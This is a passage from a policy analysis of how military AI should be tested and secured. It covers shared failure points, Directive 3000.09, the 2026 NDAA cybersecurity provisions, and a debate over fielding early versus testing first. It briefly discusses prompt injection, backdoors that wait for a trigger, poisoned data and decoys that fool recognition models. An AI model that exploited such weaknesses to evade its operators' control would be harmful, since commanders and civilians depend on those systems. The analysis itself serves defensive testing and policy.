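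Variety also multiplies the connections between systems. NGC2 has roughly 40 applications. If each of 40 applications exchanged data directly with every other, engineers would have to build and defend 780 connections, compared with 40 if each connected to a common data layer instead.

Using several different systems helps an army keep working but makes it harder to keep secrets. Suppose four different systems hold the same war plan, and an enemy has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each. The chance that the enemy disables all four is 0.01%, but the chance that it reads the plan in at least one is 34%.

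These are strong arguments for standard software, and the cases from 2026 do little to weaken them. The clearest common-cause failures that year involved a satellite service that someone outside the military could restrict. Better patching and training wouldn't have restored the connection. An army has much more reason to pay for a second satellite provider, or for drones that can use another kind of link, than to run four data layers.

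The Army's plan for NGC2 seems a reasonable compromise, provided units can still fight without the data layer. A voice radio and a printed map are useful backups because they share little with it. But they can't carry drone video, so the Army has to decide which tasks need a backup of similar capacity.

The Army could also install each update in one division a week before the others. A fault that appeared within the week would then affect only that division. But the other divisions would wait a week longer for urgent security repairs, so the Army might delay only routine updates.

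### Switching off a shared service

Ordinary exercises are a slow way to find common causes of failure. In the example with four channels, a brigade would need about 27 separate trials without a total failure to be 95% confident that the true rate of such failures was below 10.7%. One trial may be enough to reveal a common cause if the organisers switch off whatever they suspect the channels share. III Armored Corps discovered a common cause by accident in 2024, when one failed component cut it off from its division.

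A good test would remove a service from a whole division without warning the soldiers. The Army has already cut off one cavalry squadron from its satellites and cloud, but neighbouring units kept theirs and could have helped. The organisers could run several such tests:

| What they remove | What still working would show |
|---|---|
| Every terminal that uses one satellite company | The other channels don't secretly depend on it |
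| All data centres in one region | Copies elsewhere are complete and units can reach them |
| The common data layer, including local copies | Staff can plan and give orders without it |
| One recognition model | Another model or a person can take over |
| Every computer with one type of chip | Enough other equipment remains to continue |

Testers should keep each service off for at least a day, since batteries and locally stored data may hide a problem for the first few hours. They should record which tasks stopped, how long each took to resume and which backups failed at the same time. A safety team would need a separate radio that doesn't use the service being tested.

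Records from normal training can also help show whether backups fail together. If two channels fail independently, each 37% of the time, the second should be down 37% of the time when the first is down. In the example with a shared event, the figure is 49%. A gap like that would give engineers a reason to look for a part that both channels use, although bad weather could also cause the gap.

Armies also need to test whether their software depends on its supplier. Hellander says that Scaleout's software runs without contacting the company, even to check its licence. An army could test such a claim by disconnecting the software from the company for a month and seeing whether it still works.

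## Should military AI be secured before it is fielded or fixed in use?

Disconnecting software from its supplier for a month is a good way to expose a hidden dependence on that supplier, but an army at war may need the software during that time. The Pentagon's leaders and many Ukrainian developers would field AI early and fix the faults that combat reveals. Independent testers want evidence that a system works under attack before soldiers rely on it. Some AI developers and humanitarian organisations would keep AI out of certain tasks until someone shows it can do them reliably.

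### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose latest published text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Most terminal guidance is therefore semi-autonomous, but Russia's V2U appears to be autonomous.

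The directive requires realistic testing of both kinds. They must work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which in practice means jamming, spoofing and decoys. The armed services must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests.

Developers must protect the weapon's hardware and software against tampering and intrusion, in proportion to the harm an intruder could do. Any AI in the weapon must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs, which the weapon will take by itself, and how to switch each function on or off. A Patriot crew needed such a display in 2003, when it readied its launchers apparently without realising that the system would then fire.

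Finally, the weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator, and jamming removes the second option. Suppose a drone has permission to search a 2 km square for ten minutes. If the link is down when the time runs out, the drone has to break off, so a jammer can save the target. The drone also needs accurate navigation to stay inside the square. With only inertial sensors, it could drift far enough in ten minutes to attack well outside the square without its computer detecting an error.

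Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The second exemption would probably cover Patriot in its usual role, but the ordinary testing rules would still apply.

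The directive doesn't cover unarmed drones, even if artillery fires at the coordinates they send back. It also seems to leave out Maven, because a decision-support system isn't a weapon. CSIS argues that the chain of software between sensor and weapon should itself count as a weapon system.

It isn't clear how much the senior review has constrained anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of it in cases of urgent military need. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lists a provision that requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, in a notice that gives the reasons and expected duration and may be partly secret.

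The definitions are also open to argument. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation. When the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether each one still belongs to the group the operator selected. An operator with a working link could decide, but without a link the drones have to follow whatever rule somebody set before launch.

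Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous sometimes depends on how it is used. Anduril's Altius drone can find and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If a change of settings can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, heavy jamming gives a unit a good reason to make that change. Testers therefore need to try every mode the weapon has, not only the one its current users prefer.

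### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in late July, and no new text seems to have become public by early December. Any changes are therefore unknown, and the 2023 version remains the best guide.

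The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also requires military AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance even outside the intended operating conditions. Under the memorandum, no company or enemy should be able to disable a system that troops depend on, or change it without the government's approval. Officials had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI.

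A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update. Gallego (2026) points out that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to restrict American bases or overflights. An enemy would then have a reason to cause one. This is a serious argument for testing, because the enemy wouldn't have to defeat the weapon in general, only make it hit the wrong target once in a country that hosts American bases or allows overflights.

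Some in Congress want to put the safeguards into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the directive's review process permanent, require weapons to record how they selected targets, and set up a register of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version left more to the Pentagon, and Congress had not passed a final law by early December.

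### What Congress required for 2026

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the fiscal 2026 defence law enacted on 18 December 2025, orders a single cybersecurity policy for all the Pentagon's AI, including software that isn't part of a weapon. The policy must address tampering, prompt injection, stolen models and compromised suppliers, and set standards for testing and monitoring. The Pentagon's existing guide to securing AI lets organisations choose which controls suit their systems, so a binding policy could significantly improve security.

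The policy was due by mid-June 2026. A report on how well current practices work, including the risks from AI that staff use without permission, was due on 31 August. Neither document has clearly appeared in public. The Pentagon may still have delivered the report, since the law requires it to go to two congressional committees but does not require publication.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for companies that build, store or host military AI. The framework must cover poisoned data, counterfeit parts, insider threats and theft, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. The Pentagon must then write these rules into its contracts, but it must also weigh their benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. The law sets no date for finishing the framework.

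Two shorter provisions concern the people who find faults. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) sets a deadline of 18 December 2026 for adding the particular risks of AI to the cybersecurity training that all military and civilian staff must take. Section 1507 bars the defence secretary from abolishing certain red teams that support weapons testing unless Congress first receives a formal certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Even if the teams are kept, they may lack the money or time to test much.

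*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team to assess AI models across the Pentagon. The team has until June 2027 to write a standard assessment method, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to apply it to every major system. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military work and could cause serious harm if an enemy compromised it. Maven almost certainly qualifies, and most of its present users will have worked with it for over a year before the assessment is due. Congress has in effect accepted that systems already in use will be assessed after they are fielded.

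### The suspension of contractor certification

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme that checks whether contractors' own computers are secure. CMMC's second phase would have required many more firms to pass an outside assessment. The Pentagon suspended that phase before its start date of 10 November 2026, citing the burden on smaller firms, according to *Headlines*, a newsletter on defence procurement.

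According to the announcement, more than 100,000 firms still needed an assessment, but there were only about 100 assessors. If each assessor completed one assessment a week, the work would have taken about 20 years.

The suspension applies to outside assessments, and firms must still protect their computers. But the Pentagon now has to rely more on firms' own reports, and an intruder may find it easiest to alter an update at a small supplier of drone software. The case shows a practical weakness in any plan to certify first, because if certifiers can't keep up, officials have to stop buying or drop the requirement.

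### Allied and Chinese requirements

NATO members adopted principles for military AI in 2021 that resemble the American ones. Under them, each use should be explicit and well defined, members should test safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life, and people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles leave the details of testing largely to each member's own procedures.

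Britain's 2022 policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A Ministry of Defence directive from 2024, JSP 936, adds duties for organisations that develop or use AI, such as naming senior officers responsible for it and seeking higher-level approval for riskier uses. Like the American directive, it relies on judgement about what suits the context.

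China has published less about its internal rules. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, it described the autonomous weapons it would ban as ones that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. This definition is narrow because it excludes almost any weapon with an off switch. A drone that its crew can stop only while the communications link works would be hard to classify. A 2021 Chinese position paper calls for human control and more reliable systems, but China doesn't appear to have published a testing directive comparable to the American one.

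### The case for fielding early

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth treated delay as a greater danger than imperfect AI and set a target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Later orders applied the same thinking to other equipment. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a memo in November to reform the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons.

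The Senate Appropriations Committee shares the Pentagon leaders' complaint about slowness. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises slow procurement and delays in applying lessons from modern battlefields.

The best argument for fielding military AI quickly is that a test covers only the methods the enemy is using at the time. Russian troops can repaint a lorry in less than a week, and their jammers have spread across almost all the frequencies that drones use. Ukrainian developers respond by retraining their models often. A model might pass a three-month test for conditions that no longer exist. During those months, crews would have to keep flying the older version, which also gets people killed.

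A rough calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a unit flies 100 drones a week and hits with half of them. A working update raises the hit rate to 75% for eight weeks, until the enemy adapts. A faulty update cuts the rate to 25% until crews notice and go back to the old version. A two-week test would catch every faulty update but use up two of the eight weeks.

| Share of updates that are faulty | Time before crews notice | Average extra hits if fielded at once | Average extra hits after a two-week test |
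|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 week | 178 | 135 |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 160 | 135 |
| 30% | 1 week | 133 | 105 |
| 30% | 8 weeks | 80 | 105 |

Fielding the update immediately is better in three of the four cases. Testing it first is better only when faults are common and crews are slow to notice them. A 12-week test would never be better, because the update would be useless before it arrived.

The table counts only hits, so it leaves out the most important harm, which is a faulty update that sends drones at friendly troops or a civilian bus. That can't be weighed against a few dozen extra lorries. The table's figures also depend on the old version being easy to restore. Ukraine is unusually well placed to do this because its attack drones are cheap, most fly only once and many of their developers work in the same country as the front. A ship in the Pacific may be unable to receive a repair while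 its satellite link is down.

Combat will not expose every fault either. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. The NGC2 prototype kept no logs of what users did, so it would have given the Army little to learn from. An army at peace gets no combat experience of its own and has to rely on another country's. Ukrainian practice also includes some testing, such as the Avengers team's checks, which a computer can run quickly.

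### The case for testing first

People who build a system often judge its weaknesses poorly, as GAO's 2018 findings on American weapons suggest. An independent tester has less reason to be optimistic and, ideally, has the power to delay the system. A fault found before fielding is also cheaper to repair, since it is in one prototype rather than thousands of drones, and the enemy hasn't yet had a chance to exploit it.

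Several weapons have worked in easier conditions and then failed under jamming. The clearest case is the Excalibur artillery shell, whose reported hit rate in Ukraine fell from about 70% to 6%. Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, said in April 2024 that a ground-launched version of an air-dropped bomb hadn't worked in Ukraine either, partly because of electromagnetic interference. He said soldiers will try such a weapon a few times and then throw it aside. Early Skydio drones also struggled with Russian jamming, and the company used its experience in Ukraine to design a better model.

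These failures had more to do with radio and navigation than with AI models, but they are relevant to both sides of the dispute. Realistic jamming before delivery might well have exposed the problems with the bomb and the early drones. When a weapon is fielded early and fails, soldiers may lose confidence in it and not try the repaired version. The Excalibur shell, however, worked well in its first weeks of combat and failed when the Russians adapted, so it would probably have passed even a perfect test at the start. It needed repeated testing and a way to modify it quickly.

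Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review before development and another before fielding if the algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval. On a strict reading, a model that developers retrain every week could be under review permanently. Officials could avoid this by approving a range of changes in advance. For instance, a team might be free to add pictures of newly painted lorries to the training data, as long as the model still passed a fixed set of tests, but would need fresh approval to add a new kind of target.

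Rare errors are much harder to test for. To be 95% confident that a model makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers need about 3,000 trials without a single such mistake. At 50 flights a day, that takes two months. Testers can run thousands of trials in an afternoon with recorded images, but these don't show what happens when the model faces jamming, mud and a decoy at once. An enemy who looks for the model's weak point will also find it more often than random trials do.

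### The shortage of testers and ranges

Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut by two-thirds the funding of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. That office would have to oversee much of this work, and the Senate committee's draft would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against an adaptive enemy. Congress can reject the cut, but with a third of the money the office could hardly do more testing than before.

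Suitable test sites are also scarce. American restrictions ruled out large-scale GPS jamming even for Ivy Mass. Simulating the effects of jamming is good enough for training a crew, but it doesn't test how a receiver's antenna performs under a strong signal. Shield AI got better evidence by flying against jammers in Ukraine than it could easily have got at home, but few programmes can send their equipment to a country at war.

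The White House memorandum calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A draft by the House Armed Services Committee would set up regional test hubs and a central list of sites that the armed forces could use, including those of universities and companies. The list would help a small firm find an empty range, but the firm would still need permission to jam satellite navigation there. New ranges would probably need remote land, agreed times and frequencies, and a resident team that plays the enemy and keeps changing its methods.

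Testers can save scarce range time for the worst faults. A target tracker that sometimes loses a lorry can go to the front after a few days of trials, because a fault usually wastes one drone. A red team should spend weeks attacking the data layer that a whole division shares and the system that signs software updates, because a fault in either could spread to thousands of machines.

### The case for keeping AI out of some tasks

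Some mistakes are too serious to fix afterwards. The Senate committee's draft would forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Nobody proposes to learn from combat experience with nuclear launch decisions, and no realistic number of trials could show that the risk was low enough. The draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, though a separate Senate bill would.

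Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed limits on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance, arguing that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Its objection to supplier limits has some merit for resilience, because a military that depends on a supplier's permission can lose a tool in the middle of a war. But that objection is about who should set the limits and doesn't show that the models are reliable.

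The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed broader limits in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The rest could be used only against military targets, in places without civilians, for a limited time and area, and with a person able to step in. The last condition is the hardest to meet under jamming. A drone attacking a radar at sea might still meet the others after losing its link to the operator, but one searching a town for soldiers would fail several of them even with a perfect link.

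The known weaknesses of current models give this position considerable support. Models can't reliably recognise an unfamiliar image, prompt injection has no complete fix, and a good decoy can fool both the camera and the operator. Neither testing nor a later patch removes a weakness that has no known remedy, so the only sure protection is to limit what the system may do.

One objection is that the enemy may not accept such limits. Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. If one side's drones abort their missions when they lose contact and the other side's continue, the more careful side loses some battles it could have won. Requiring AI to be "shown to be reliable" could also become a permanent ban if nobody defines how reliable is enough. People make mistakes too, as when the crew of the Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for a descending warplane, so a fair standard would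 compare the AI with trained people doing the same task under the same attack.

How much an army gives up by limiting its use of AI also depends on the task. It gives up very little by keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions, but would give up a great deal by banning terminal guidance against vehicles that a pilot has already chosen. Most of the disagreement is about drones that search for their own targets, where the military gain is large and the evidence on errors is poor.

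### How to find out which approach works

The Army could give the same version of a system to a red team and to a unit in a heavily jammed exercise, without letting either see what the other found. Suppose the red team finds 40 serious faults and the unit finds 20, with 15 on both lists. The red team would then have caught three-quarters of the faults the soldiers found, while the soldiers would have caught fewer than half of the red team's. That would favour testing before fielding. If the red team had caught only three of the soldiers' 20, the Army would have good reason to get new systems to units sooner.

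Updates offer another way to compare testing first with fixing in use. For changes that pose little danger to civilians, developers could send each update to a randomly chosen half of the units immediately and to the rest after a two-week test. After a dozen updates, the records would show how often the test caught a fault, how quickly crews with the untested version noticed those faults, and how much harm the delay caused. The calculation above used assumed values for all three. Ukraine could probably collect this data fastest because it updates so often.

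The proposed register of failures and near misses would help with rarer and more serious errors if units report honestly and the register also counts uneventful missions. That count is needed to calculate error rates, since ten mistaken attacks in 100 missions is a much higher rate than ten in 100,000. Each entry would also need to include whether a test before fielding had covered the same conditions and how long a repair took to reach every unit.

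Deciding which tasks AI should not be given requires a harder test. A red team with full knowledge of how the system works would have to attack it for months, changing its methods after each failure, and trained people would have to face the same decoys and false data for comparison. SABER should provide some of this evidence for ground vehicles and small drones, if DARPA publishes the results. No armed force has published the most important figure for drones that choose their own targets, which is how often they attack something they shouldn't after losing contact.
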